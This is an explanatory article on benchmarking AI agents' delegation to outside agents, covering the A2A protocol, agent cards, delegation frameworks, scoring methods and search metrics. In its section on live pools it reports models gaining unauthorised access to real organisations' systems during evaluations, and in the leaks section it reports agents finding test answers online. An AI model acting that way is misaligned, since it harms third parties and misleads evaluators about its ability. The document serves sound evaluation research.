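# Measuring an AI agent's skill at finding, vetting and orchestrating outside agents

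## What it means for one AI agent to hire another

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal over many steps. A language model decides each step, and tools such as a web browser carry it out. Some jobs are too hard for one agent to do well, and others cost more than they should if it does everything itself. The agent can then hand part of the work to another agent, possibly one that a different company runs and charges for. Delegating well is a separate skill, which researchers have begun to measure, mostly with helpers that the tester supplies and seldom with independent paid agents.

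In an invented but ordinary example, a small manufacturer asks its agent for a report on the Japanese market for home heat pumps, due the next morning, with $40 to spend on outside help. Much of the evidence is in twelve Japanese company filings, and the agent runs on a cheap model that struggles with Japanese accounting prose. It searches a listing of agents for translators of financial documents and finds three that look suitable. It sends all three the same page, which already has an official English version, and compares their translations with that version. One translator invents a footnote. The other two do well, and the agent hires the cheaper one at $2 a filing, payable on acceptance.

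While the translator works, the agent starts a helper of its own to draw charts from import statistics. Three filings arrive and pass the agent's checks. In the fourth, the divisions' sales don't add up to the company's total because the translator has rendered *oku*, a unit of a hundred million, as millions, so one division's sales appear as a hundredth of the real figure. The agent sends the filing back, gets the same error again, and then hears nothing more. It pays for the three filings it accepted, rechecks them for the same mistake, and gives the other nine to the runner-up at $3 each. The outside work costs $33 in total. The manufacturer has never heard of the translator, so if a figure in the finished report is wrong, it will complain to whoever runs the reporting agent.

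The model in this story is the trained network that produces text, including the agent's decisions about what to do. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and the means to call other agents. Together, the model and harness make up the agent. The manufacturer's agent is the delegating agent, since it hands out work and is responsible for the result. The translators are providers, which are outside agents run by someone else. The chart-maker is a subagent, a helper started inside the delegating agent's own system. The searchable listing is an agent directory, and the description each translator publishes of itself is its agent card.

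The difference between a subagent and a provider affects how to interpret much of the evidence on delegation. The delegating agent's developer usually knows what model a subagent runs on and what instructions it has, and a subagent has no price to negotiate and no reason to oversell itself. A test with subagents can therefore show whether an agent splits up work sensibly, but it shows much less about whether the agent would notice a false advertisement or a bad deal.

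### How agents reach one another

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for delegating work from one company's agent to another's. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, IBM merged a competing protocol into it in August, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. A2A is now part of the Agentic AI Foundation, as is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how an agent uses a tool.

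Four kinds of object pass between the agents. The card describes the provider. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier, a history and a current state, such as "working" or "failed". Messages carry text, files or data, and an artifact is what the task produced, here the English text of a filing. The design assumes that the provider is opaque. As Ghumare puts it, the delegating agent gets none of the provider's tools, memory, model or internal plan, only the card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through. The provider itself reports these states, so the filing with the shrunken division would have arrived marked "completed".

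Before any of this, the delegating agent has to get a card. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how the agent receives a task and one or more provider addresses, fetches the cards at those addresses, passes their free text to its language model, decides whether to call the provider, and gets a result back. A2A does not settle where the addresses come from. They may come from a curated registry, a list that a developer typed in, or a file at a fixed location on the provider's web domain. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* recommends the last option for agents meant to be found by the public.

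Version 1.0 of the card has 14 fields, 8 of them required. The contents below follow the schema in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

| Field | Required | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description | Yes | Free text on what the agent is and what it is for |
| Skills | Yes | A list of abilities, each with an identifier, name, description and keywords, and optionally sample requests |
| Supported interfaces | Yes | Addresses and connection types, in order of preference |
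| Capabilities | Yes | Protocol features, such as live progress updates, and any extensions |
| Default input and output modes | Yes | The kinds of file or data the agent takes and returns (two fields) |
| Version | Yes | The version of the agent |
| Provider | No | The organisation's name and website |
| Security schemes, security requirements | No | How a caller must identify itself |
| Signatures | No | Cryptographic signatures over the card |
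| Documentation, icon | No | Links |

The standard card has no field for a price, a record of past jobs or a test result. A provider could include any of these in free text or through an extension, but doesn't have to. Separate payment protocols handle money. Providers advertise their agents mainly through the skills field. Google Cloud defines a skill as "largely a descriptive concept", a set of behaviours that the agent is likely to succeed at. Ghumare finds the sample requests "closer to product copy than to documentation".

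So the claims on a card normally come from the provider itself. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls this "Self-Declaration" and considers it good enough for a closed marketplace, where somebody has vetted the members, but not for an open network, where anyone can advertise a skill they lack. Version 1.0 added optional signed cards, which the Agentic AI Foundation presents as a means of verifying identity. A signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. But a correctly signed card can still misstate what the agent can do, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress. One proposed remedy, the AgentFacts format, separates what a provider asserts about itself from what an accredited third party has signed for. The survey *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (2025) lists standard benchmarks, sandbox trials and peer endorsements as other ways to check declared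 abilities. The one-page trial in the heat-pump job is an informal version of a sandbox trial.

The protocol also doesn't define what the parties owe each other. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), A2A standardises the exchange between two organisations' agents but not the legal relationship between the organisations, and it provides no way to attach obligations to the legal person behind each agent. A term such as "payable on acceptance" therefore has to come from a separate agreement.

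The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) claims more than 150 supporting organisations and production use in several industries. Searches for public cards, however, have found few. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 22,341 hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces, which one would expect to be early adopters. Of these hosts, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers served a card. A company can use A2A heavily while keeping its cards in a private registry, so these counts are compatible with the Linux Foundation's figures. But they suggest that the open market, in which an agent chooses among providers it doesn't already know, is still tiny, which is probably one reason testers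 so often build their own pool of helpers.

### Delegation as a sequence of decisions

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the fullest account of what a delegating agent ought to do. It defines delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles, clear intent and some way of establishing trust. In the heat-pump job, the translator has authority to read twelve filings but not the manufacturer's customer list. Its responsibility is to translate the filings, and its accountability means it must answer for the outcome. Under this scheme, the delegating agent remains accountable too. If A hires B, B hires C, and a loss starts with C, B must answer to A for the loss and then seek redress from C.

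This is why they hold that delegation involves more than dividing a job into parts. They list eleven properties of a task that affect whether and how to delegate it: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background the worker needs, and how sensitive it is) and subjectivity. The framework relies heavily on verifiability, reversibility and cost.

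Verifiability is how hard and how expensive it is to check the result. A stranger can be given a computer program to write if there are good tests for it, since the tests will catch many of the stranger's mistakes. Open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision. Tomašev and colleagues derive from this a rule they call contract-first decomposition, under which an agent delegates work only if the outcome can be checked precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting the work until the pieces match the checks available. "Summarise the Japanese market" fails the rule, while "Translate this filing and keep every table" partly passes because the agent can check the tables by addition. The prose around the tables remains just as hard to check, however small the pieces, and it is unclear how much real work the rule would leave fit for delegation.

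A mistake matters more when it cannot be reversed. The delegating agent can discard a bad translation and order another, but it cannot recall an email or undo a trade. Under the framework, an agent can therefore reassign failed work automatically if the effects are reversible, but it stops or calls a human if they are irreversible and the stakes are high.

The cost of hiring another agent includes the provider's fee, negotiating, drawing up terms, checking the work, and the computation the delegating agent uses to think about all this. Below some level of difficulty, which the paper calls a complexity floor, these overheads exceed the value of the task and the agent should do the work itself. Three trial pages and a comparison make sense for twelve filings but not for a two-line press release. Above the floor, the agent can still do the task itself, or it can start a subagent whose abilities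 it knows, return to a provider it already trusts, or try a new one. Each option has its own expected cost and degree of confidence.

In the framework, the delegating agent keeps watching for signs of trouble after work begins, such as slow progress, overspending, a failed check or silence, and switches providers partway if necessary. The translator in the story showed two of these signs. Switching can cause problems too, and the authors warn that a task can bounce back and forth between two barely qualified providers.

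Tomašev and colleagues base their proposed framework on research on human organisations and earlier work on multi-agent systems, but they do not measure whether agents that follow it do better. Parts of it also assume machinery that the standard agent card does not supply, such as contracts that hold payment in escrow and signed receipts for finished work. For measurement, the framework is useful as a list of decisions that somebody could score.

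In August 2026 the paper's first author and a Google Cloud colleague turned it into advice for businesses. *How agents can delegate better* (Tomasev and Yadav, 2026) gives four principles: verify delegated work, be smart about cost, respect sensitive data, and beware the "zone of indifference". On cost, it advises against sending a payroll problem to a lightweight model or a spreadsheet reformatting job to a strong one. On data, it says an agent should pass on only the access that the assignment needs. The American executive Chester Barnard coined the term "zone of indifference" in 1938 for the range of requests an employee carries out without thinking about them. For example, if the manufacturer's agent asks for a translation of last year's sales table when the report needs the forecast, a compliant translator will accurately translate the wrong table.

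The article is more explicit than the paper about the limits of verification. It says that a plan in which everything can be graded may not be achievable, and proposes using human judgement for the parts that can't be graded. It also says the paper proved its points, which overstates a conceptual argument. Its examples mostly involve an orchestrating agent and subagents within one company's workflow, where the problem of an unknown agent's false card rarely arises.

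### Six skills, and why solo ability does not settle them

The heat-pump job drew on six skills that a tester can examine separately:

- Search: finding providers that could do the work.
- Choice: deciding whether to delegate at all, and to whom.
- Vetting: judging a provider before hiring it, and its work before accepting it.
- Payment: agreeing terms and paying what is due.
- Coordination: splitting the job, keeping several workers in step and combining what they return.
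- Recovery: noticing that a provider has failed and getting the work done anyway.

A score for the finished report combines all six with the quality of the translators. An agent with poor vetting could still turn in a good report if the first provider it found happened to be honest and competent.

The agent that does a task best may not be the best at delegating it, and Tomašev and colleagues give several reasons why. One is the authority gradient, a term from aviation for a gap in experience or rank so wide that it impedes communication. An expert who forgets what a novice does not know gives incomplete instructions, and a highly capable agent may likewise overestimate a provider and set it too hard a task. The provider may make matters worse, because language models tend to comply with a request rather than question it. Another reason is poor calibration. To delegate well, an agent has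 to judge its own abilities and those of others accurately, but current models are prone to overconfidence, and an overconfident agent keeps work it should delegate. A third reason is that an agent may be able and authorised to do a task without knowing enough to judge whether another agent can be trusted with it.

The reverse case, a weak worker that delegates well, has a precedent in machine learning. In feudal reinforcement learning, one part of a system (the manager) learns to set goals for another part (the worker), and gets better at this without mastering the worker's actions. Both parts belong to a single system, so this is closer to using subagents than to hiring outside agents. A weak worker can also delegate well because checking work can be easier than doing it. The manufacturer's agent could not have translated the fourth filing reliably, but it could check the translation by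 adding up a column.

That advantage disappears when checking the work requires the same knowledge as doing it. If the translator had turned "sales may fall" into "sales will fall", every table would still have added up, and an agent with weak Japanese would probably have accepted the filing. The agent could hire a second translator to check the first, but it would then have to vet the second one too.

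## Setting up the test and separating the agent's skill from its providers' skill

A test of how well the manufacturer's agent delegates needs translators, which can be agents that real businesses sell, copies of such agents, or agents that the tester invents. The tester then decides what the agent under test may see, spend and do for itself, and which other runs to compare its score with. A good report may be due more to good translators than to good delegation, and much of the test design is meant to separate the two.

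### The provider pool

A live pool consists of independent agents that anyone can hire. It is the only kind of pool with real prices, advertising and breakdowns, but it is hard to keep constant between tests. A translator that garbles *oku* in March may run on a better model by April, which would make the test easier for an agent that takes it in April. Providers don't always announce such changes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 test runs of single agents, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. It reports that Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, put a newer version of DeepSeek R1 behind the same address on the day the new version was released. Results from before and after the switch can't be compared, even though they appear to describe the same model.

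The tester can instead keep a frozen copy of each provider (its model, instructions and tools) and run it on machines the tester controls. The copy has the original's abilities but not its commercial behaviour, such as raising prices or turning down jobs. Few businesses would hand over such a copy, so in practice a frozen pool tends to be a set of ordinary models that the tester uses as providers. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 11 models from seven vendors and fixed the list and prices as of 29 April 2026. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to a company hosting the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenRouter's default settings could serve the same model at different numerical precision from one call to the next, which can change its answers. Fixing the list of models therefore keeps the providers less constant than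 storing the models themselves would.

The tester gives a simulated provider a card, a price, and defects of a known kind and frequency. If the tester plants the *oku* error in the fourth filing, every agent encounters it, and the tester can count how many notice. But the pool contains only the kinds of dishonesty and incompetence that the tester thought of. For example, if the cheapest translator is always the fraud, an agent can pass just by avoiding the lowest price.

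| Pool | Realism | Repeatability | Risk to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live providers | Real prices, claims and failures | Low, since providers change without notice | High, since money, data and messages go to strangers |
| Frozen copies | Real abilities, no commercial behaviour | High if the tester stores the models, lower if it only fixes their names | Low if the copies cannot reach the internet |
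| Simulated providers | As good as the tester's script | High if the tester also fixes the model or replies behind the script | Low on a closed network |

The delegation benchmarks in this section, including DecisionBench, all use subagents that the tester supplied. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets every main agent build its helpers from the same pool of models, and *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines helpers by role, such as a financial-market analyst or a report builder. Because the helpers are subagents, the results are better evidence about assigning and combining work than about hiring unfamiliar outside agents.

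A live pool also exposes people who never agreed to take part in a test. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during evaluations that it wrongly believed had no internet connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in evaluations that the same partner had built.

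Anthropic's list of precautions that could have helped includes checking every path to the internet before a run and watching the logs during it. Both apply to delegation tests, which are harder to seal because the agent has to reach outsiders. One workable setup is a gateway that connects the agent only to providers that have consented, and accounts that the tester owns and can cap. But the gateway doesn't control what the providers do next. If a translator passes a filing to its own helper, the text reaches a company the tester has never dealt with, so the agreement with each provider has to cover further delegation. The list of consenting providers is also much smaller than an open market, so this setup is a poor test of search.

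It usually seems sensible to do most runs with simulated or frozen providers and repeat a small share with live ones. If the agents rank in roughly the same order with both, the cheaper providers are probably good enough for ranking them. If the order differs, they leave out something that matters about live providers.

### What the agent may see, spend and do itself

DecisionBench gives the agent a tool for calling a helper. Each call specifies the helper's name, the subtask and a budget in dollars. The helper receives the text of the subtask and its own standing instructions, but none of the earlier conversation. Its answer comes back to the agent like any other tool result. The agent can make at most ten of these calls per task, and in some versions of the test it can also look up a description of each helper.

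These details determine which skills the test covers. Because the helper sees only the subtask, the agent has to write a brief that makes sense on its own. A brief like "do the fourth one the same way" would fail. If the tester forwarded the whole conversation instead, a capable helper could fill the gaps in a bad brief, and the score would rise even though the agent had not delegated any better.

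The information the agent gets about its helpers matters just as much. If it sees only the names of well-known models, it can rely on what it learned about them in training, which wouldn't help with an unknown translator. If it sees the helpers' agent cards, it has to judge their advertising. If it gets a table of past results, someone else has already done much of the vetting, and the test mostly measures whether the agent can read the table and act on it.

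A test's budget needs to cover the main agent and all its subagents together. Ding and colleagues gave every main agent and every subagent its own allowance of 100 steps and 128,000 tokens of working text (a token is a word or part of a word), so a main agent with five subagents can use several times the steps and text available to an agent working alone. This fairly reflects how people use subagents, and the researchers report the cost. But if the agent does better with subagents, the extra computation may be the reason. A useful control is to give the solo agent the same total budget, for instance by letting it attempt the task several times and pick its best answer.

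The tester also has to decide whether the agent keeps its own tools. The test covers the decision whether to delegate only if the agent keeps them, because without them it has to delegate.

Instructions can also bias the result. The main agents in MS-Eval receive rules on when to delegate, profiles of the available subagents, and worked examples. An agent that delegates well with this help has shown that it can, but testing whether it would do so unprompted requires a run with a neutral prompt.

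Finally, the tester should check whether the agent delegated at all. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations in DecisionBench, agents called a helper only 89 times in 7,260 task attempts, apparently because they stuck to the written service policy. Gao and colleagues warn against using those figures alone to compare methods of delegation. An average over all tasks would hide how rarely agents delegated on τ-bench, so a report should always give the number of delegations next to the score.

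### Solo, delegated and ceiling runs

A delegated score has little meaning on its own, because 70% may be good for one agent and poor for another. It is easier to interpret alongside the agent's score when working alone on the same tasks and the best score it could have achieved with the helpers available.

The solo and delegated runs should use the same model, harness, tools and tasks, and differ only in whether the agent has anyone to delegate to. Changing the harness can easily affect the results more than delegation does. Kapoor and colleagues compared a general-purpose harness with specialised ones, and the specialised harness won 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark for reproducing scientific results and 11 of 12 on one for fixing software. Ding and colleagues control for this well. Both of their runs use the same 166 tasks, underlying harness and basic tools, and in the delegated run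 the main agent also gets two tools for starting subagents.

The other two benchmarks have less complete solo baselines. Gao and colleagues had not yet published a full solo run for DecisionBench. As a stand-in, they use the version in which agents know only the helpers' names, on the two sets of tasks where delegation was rare. SwarmBench has solo scores only for the models in the helper pool, and only one of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, also served as a main agent. It averaged 23.76 alone and 33.05 as a main agent, but its score on the task of downloading a batch of files fell from 40.11 to 34.30. GPT-5.4 had the highest average of any main agent, 50.49, but we can't tell how much of that came from delegating because it has no solo score.

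The ceiling is an estimate of the success rate if every delegation decision had been the best available, including the decision to keep a task. To calculate it, a tester can measure the success rates of the agent and each provider on each kind of task, then take the highest rate for each kind. Counting a task as achievable whenever any provider has solved it would inflate the ceiling with lucky successes. If ten providers each have an independent one-in-five chance of completing a task, at least one will succeed 89% of the time, but the agent has to choose before it knows who will succeed, so picking any single provider gives it only a 20% chance.

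Choosing the best provider and estimating its success rate from the same few runs also inflates the ceiling, because the top provider probably had some luck. Choosing the provider on one set of runs and estimating its success rate on another avoids this. DecisionBench uses the same runs for both. It sets aside a fifth of its tasks to measure the models' skills. Its ceiling assumes that each whole task goes to the model with the best record on the main skill involved, and that this model succeeds at the rate it achieved in those runs. The ceiling is 15 to 31 points above measured scores, and part of that gap may be luck. An agent that split tasks well among several helpers might still beat the ceiling, so it is only an estimate of the best possible score.

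The alternative is to run the agent with the decisions already made. MS-Eval gives the agent a delegation plan that the researchers prepared and uses its score with that plan as the upper bound. The advantage is that the agent has actually achieved this score. However, the researchers designed their plan to run as much work in parallel as possible and to keep bulky searches out of the main agent's working text, and another plan might cost less or succeed more often.

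With the solo score *S*, the delegated score *D* and the ceiling *C*, the share of the available improvement that the agent achieved is:

headroom captured = (*D* − *S*) / (*C* − *S*)

Zero means delegation added nothing, and 100% means the agent matched the ceiling. A negative value means the agent would have done better alone.

Ranking agents by how much they gain from helpers tends to favour agents that are bad at the work, since they have more room to improve. Suppose agent A completes 40% of a set of tasks alone and 70% with a strong pool, while agent B completes 20% alone and 60% with the same pool. The ceiling is 80% for both. B gains more, 40 points to A's 30, but A achieves 75% of its possible 40-point gain, while B achieves 67% of its possible 60-point gain.

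Headroom captured corrects for this, but it depends heavily on the ceiling. If the true ceiling were 90%, A would have captured 60% of the headroom and B 57%, nearly a tie. The tester should publish all three scores, not just the ratio, so readers can recalculate it.

### The credit problem

Both agents in the example did well partly because the pool was strong. If the average provider in it completes 65% of the tasks, an agent that gave every task to a randomly chosen provider and accepted whatever came back would score about 65%, regardless of its own ability. That is slightly better than B's 60%. If this agent had B's solo score of 20%, it would capture 75% of the headroom, the same share as A.

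The credit problem is that the final result depends on both the delegating agent and its providers, but the score doesn't show how much each contributed. A run with random assignment is an easy first check. There are also several ways to isolate the agent's share, but each leaves something out.

A test can keep the pool of helpers fixed and change the delegating agent, so that differences in scores come from the agents or from chance. SwarmBench does this, and the average scores of its ten main agents ranged from 25.15 to 50.49. That range is good evidence that models differ in how well they direct helpers, but the ranking might not hold with different helpers, and part of the difference may reflect what the main agents know about the subject.

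If the tester repeats the example with a weak pool, whose average provider completes 25% of the tasks, A scores 45% against a ceiling of 50%, and B scores 25% against a ceiling of 40%. The ceilings differ because the agent's best decision is often to do a task itself, and A is better at the tasks than B.

| Agent and pool | Solo | Delegated | Ceiling | Gain | Headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
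| A, strong pool | 40% | 70% | 80% | 30 points | 75% |
| B, strong pool | 20% | 60% | 80% | 40 points | 67% |
| A, weak pool | 40% | 45% | 50% | 5 points | 50% |
| B, weak pool | 20% | 25% | 40% | 5 points | 25% |

Each agent gains five points, but apparently in different ways. Random hiring would have pulled A down from 40% to 25%, so A must have kept much of the work it could do itself, or rejected a lot of bad results. B's 25% is exactly what random hiring would produce. This wasn't visible with the strong pool, because almost any provider in it was better than B. For the same reason, a pool that mixes good and bad providers is more informative than one with only competent providers.

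SwarmBench bars main agents from using tools and hides part of the task from them so that they can't raise their scores by doing the work themselves. An agent's own ability can still affect its score. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-30b-a3b, the weakest main agent overall, scored 69, while the best solo score among the pool's models was 31.56. It may have worked out part of the solution in its instructions to the helpers, or it may have gained from comparing several attempts, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Removing tools also makes the test less like real use, where an agent can take a job back when a provider does it poorly.

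**Each stage should be scored only on the jobs that succeeded at the stage before.** For example, two agents might each get 100 translation jobs. The first finds a competent translator in 80 jobs, hires a competent one in 60 of those, and delivers a correct report in 45 of those, so its rates are 80%, 75% and 75%. The second finds a competent translator in 50 jobs, hires a competent one in 48 of those, and delivers a correct report in 45 of those, so its rates are 50%, 96% and 94%. Both have a final score of 45%, but the first needs to improve at choosing and checking, and the second at searching.

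Even these rates can mislead, because the agents no longer face the same jobs after the first stage. An agent that found translators for 50 jobs may have found them for the 50 easiest, which would raise its later scores. To avoid this, the tester can start every agent from the same prepared point, for example with three translators already found and their sample pages in hand, though this takes more work. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in diagnosing failures from logs. To know whether an error caused a failure, they would have had to save the state of the run at that point, correct the error and replay the rest, which was beyond their computing budget.

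In practice, a tester can't run every check on every agent. A fixed, mixed pool of providers, a run where the agent works alone, and a run where providers are assigned at random would answer most objections to a raw delegated score. Prepared starting points are worth the extra expense when the tester wants to know which of the agent's skills to improve.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

Headroom captured is noisier than an ordinary success rate because it divides one difference by another. With 100 tasks per run, and assuming that the runs are independent and the ceiling is exact, the 95% interval in the strong pool is about 52% to 98% for A's 75% and about 50% to 83% for B's 67%. Telling the two apart would take roughly 1,200 tasks per run. In the weak pool, A has only ten points of headroom, so a one-point error in its delegated score moves the ratio by ten points, and the interval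 around its 50% extends more than 100 points in each direction. Comparing the runs task by task narrows these intervals, since a task that is hard for an agent alone is often hard with help as well. Even so, a small test is too imprecise for ranking two agents by headroom captured, particularly when the pool adds little.

Repeated runs are expensive, and many published results lack them. Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, and Kapoor and colleagues relied on single runs for most of their evaluations. DecisionBench also ran each combination of model, task set and condition once. Its confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, which redraws tasks from the results at random, with repeats, thousands of times to see how much the average varies. This accounts for luck on individual tasks, but not for anything that affects a whole run, such as a provider's service being slower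 or less reliable that day. A single run also can't show whether the agent would hire the same provider twice. Repeating some runs of a delegation test with the providers' replies held constant, and others with the replies free to vary, would help the tester see how much of the variation comes from the agent.

Some parts of delegation, such as whether a plan was sensible, have no answer key, so testers often use another language model to judge them. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with three human experts. They judged which of two systems had written the better evaluation of an agent, so the results are only indirectly relevant to judging delegation. The model chose the same overall winner as the experts in 39 of 40 cases. It agreed with them 75% of the time on individual aspects of quality, and only 50% of the time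 on the quality of the plan.

Even the 75% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts preferred the same system in 79.5% of comparisons. A judge that always named that system would have agreed with them about as often. Model judges seem usable for detecting large differences in overall quality, but their scores for the quality of a delegation plan deserve much less weight unless the tester has compared them with human ratings of similar plans. A simple rule is safer where one will do. DecisionBench, for example, uses fixed rules to label the skill involved at each step, based on details such as which tool the agent used.

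#### Leaks and logs

Agents sometimes find the answers to a test instead of solving it. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on one benchmark in which an agent located the correct answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. Delegation creates more ways for this to happen. A provider with web access may look up the solution and return it as its own work, and the delegating agent then gets credit for choosing a skilled provider. A provider that remembers past jobs may reuse an answer from an earlier agent's run, which gives agents tested later an advantage. Each test with live providers also sends the questions to outside companies, so the tester can no longer treat them as secret.

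To keep helpers from reusing or looking up old answers, the tester can clear their memory between runs, block the sites that host the benchmark, and change names and figures so that those answers are wrong. In the heat-pump job, the tester might alter the sales figures in each filing and recalculate the totals. The tester should also check its own materials. In a customer-service benchmark, the official agent's worked examples included questions from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs they had to discard.

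They found the problem by inspecting the logs, the step-by-step records of what each agent did. They used a language model to search the logs for particular behaviour and checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. Scores alone would not have revealed the problem. They also don't distinguish an agent that declines to answer from one that exposes a customer's credit card details, because both get zero. Zhou and colleagues point out that a correct final answer can also hide faulty reasoning. In a delegation test, for example, an agent might hire a translator without reading its sample page and get a good translation by luck.

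Logs also help to distinguish an agent's bad decisions from technical faults. Across three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, although the obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure. If a model's host refuses a request because of a usage limit and the agent doesn't report the error, the evaluation software records a wrong answer. A delegated run is more likely to hit the limit because it makes more requests than a solo run, often at the same moment, and this will make delegation look worse than it is.

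With subagents, the tester can read both sides of every exchange. With a live provider, the tester usually sees only the delegating agent's side, because the A2A protocol lets providers keep their tools, memory and plans private. A tester who suspects that a live translator looked up the answer may be unable to check. This is another reason to start with providers the tester controls.

#### What the result cost

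An agent's score on delegated work should also be reported with its cost. Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost and marked the frontier, the set of agents for which no alternative, or mix of alternatives, is more accurate at the same cost. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. On web-browsing tasks, two combinations of model and harness differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. Prices also change quickly, and one model they tested had become 80% cheaper since its release. A report should therefore give the token count and the date of the prices as well as the total in dollars.

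The total cost of delegation has to include failed hires, trial pages, checking and the agent's own deliberation. MS-Eval compares cost only on tasks where the agent delegated and succeeded, on the grounds that savings on an unsolved task are meaningless. That is reasonable for measuring efficiency, but it leaves out the money a customer would still have to pay for unsuccessful help.

Suppose agent A spends $1 per task alone and $3 per task with the strong pool. Over 100 tasks, it completes 40 alone for $100, or $2.50 each. With the pool it completes 70 for $300, or about $4.29 each. The 30 additional successes cost $200, or about $6.67 each. A manufacturer that needs every report would probably pay that, but one that values a finished report at $5 should let the agent work alone, even though the agent captures 75% of the headroom when it delegates.

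## Testing whether the agent can find suitable providers

The manufacturer's agent could compare three translators only because its search had found three worth comparing. If the best translator in the directory had been listed eightieth, careful checking afterward wouldn't have helped. A test of search measures the quality of the providers an agent considers before it hires anyone.

Search in a large directory usually has two steps. Retrieval quickly scores every listing against the request and keeps a few, and reranking then assesses those few more carefully and ranks them. *From Intent to Execution* (2026) describes a recommender of this kind for a registry of agents. Retrieval comes first because it would be impractical for a language model to read the whole directory. *MCP-Eco* (2026) lists 78,302 candidate projects for MCP servers, the programs that supply agents with tools, and a directory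 of agents could grow as large.

Giving a model every available description slows it down and leads to worse choices. *SSR* (Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca, 2026) passed a model at most ten agent cards instead of all 1,000, which cut the text it had to read by 98.8% and the time it took by 70.9%. *SkillBrowser* (Ye, Jiang and Guo, 2026) tested accuracy with skill files, which are written instructions that an agent can find and load. The study kept the task and the right file the same and varied only how many descriptions the model saw. In one case, the model loaded the right file 71.2% of the time when it saw 4 descriptions and 7.1% of the time when it saw 512.

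### How to score a search

Suppose the heat-pump report needs both translated filings and current retail prices. The directory contains five providers, and the tester has already run all five on sample work. The agent's search returns them in this order:

| Rank | Provider | Sample work | Weight of the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Translator A | Suitable | 1.00 |
| 2 | Translator B | Invents footnotes | 0.63 |
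| 3 | Translator C | Suitable | 0.50 |
| 4 | Price collector D | Returns last year's prices | 0.43 |
| 5 | Price collector E | Suitable | 0.39 |

Precision is the share of the returned providers that are suitable, and recall is the share of the suitable providers that the search returned. Testers usually calculate both for the top *k* results and write the cut-off after an @ sign. Here precision@4 is two out of four, or 50%. Recall@4 is two out of three, or 67%, because the third suitable provider, E, is in fifth place.

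Neither measure changes if the top four swap places, although an agent that reads only the first two cards would care a great deal. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes order into account. It adds up the weights of the ranks that suitable providers occupy, then divides by the largest total that any order could give:

NDCG@*k* = (sum of *rel*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1) for ranks *i* = 1 to *k*) / (the same sum for the best possible order)

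Here *rel*ᵢ is 1 if the provider at rank *i* is suitable and 0 if it isn't, though a tester can also give partial credit. A and C contribute 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50. The best order would put the three suitable providers first, for a total of 2.13. NDCG@4 is therefore 1.50 / 2.13 = 0.70, which many papers would report as 70. If A and C were in third and fourth place, precision and recall would stay the same, but NDCG@4 would fall to 0.44.

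Completeness@*k* is 1 if the top *k* results include a suitable provider for every part of the job, and 0 otherwise. In the example it is 0 at four results and 1 at five. The average over many jobs is the share of jobs that the search covered fully. An agent needs high completeness when it is putting together a team, but not when it is looking for one translator.

All four measures depend on how the tester decides whether a provider is suitable. *Trade-offs in Decentralized Agentic AI Discovery Across the Compute Continuum* (2026) counts a lookup as successful if it returns at least one listing with the right skill. That is reasonable for testing directory software, but it would count finding translator B as a success.

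### What AgentSearchBench found

*AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, is the largest test that judges suitability by running the agents. It draws on 9,759 agents from the GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and a platform called AgentAI, of which 7,867 were executable. Outside developers listed these agents for public use, so the results concern real providers, but the scores ignore price and the test involves no negotiation.

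The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 2,952 concrete queries from the agents' documentation, such as a request for a mind map of a particular *Nature* article. Of these, 500 combine two to four subtasks that may need different agents. Another 259 tasks are broad descriptions, such as "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources", and each stands for about ten concrete queries.

For each query, the researchers used a mix of three search methods to pick 20 likely agents, then ran them. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and an agent that scored 4 or 5 counted as suitable. This took 66,740 runs in all. Three annotators with PhD-level AI expertise checked 500 of the grades and agreed with the model on 96.67% of them. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.93, so the grading is probably one of the stronger parts of the benchmark. However, the labels still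 depend partly on text matching, because an agent gets reduced credit for completing a task that its documentation doesn't cover.

| Best published result | Concrete queries | Broad descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, published as NDCG@5 | 37.5 | 23.1 |
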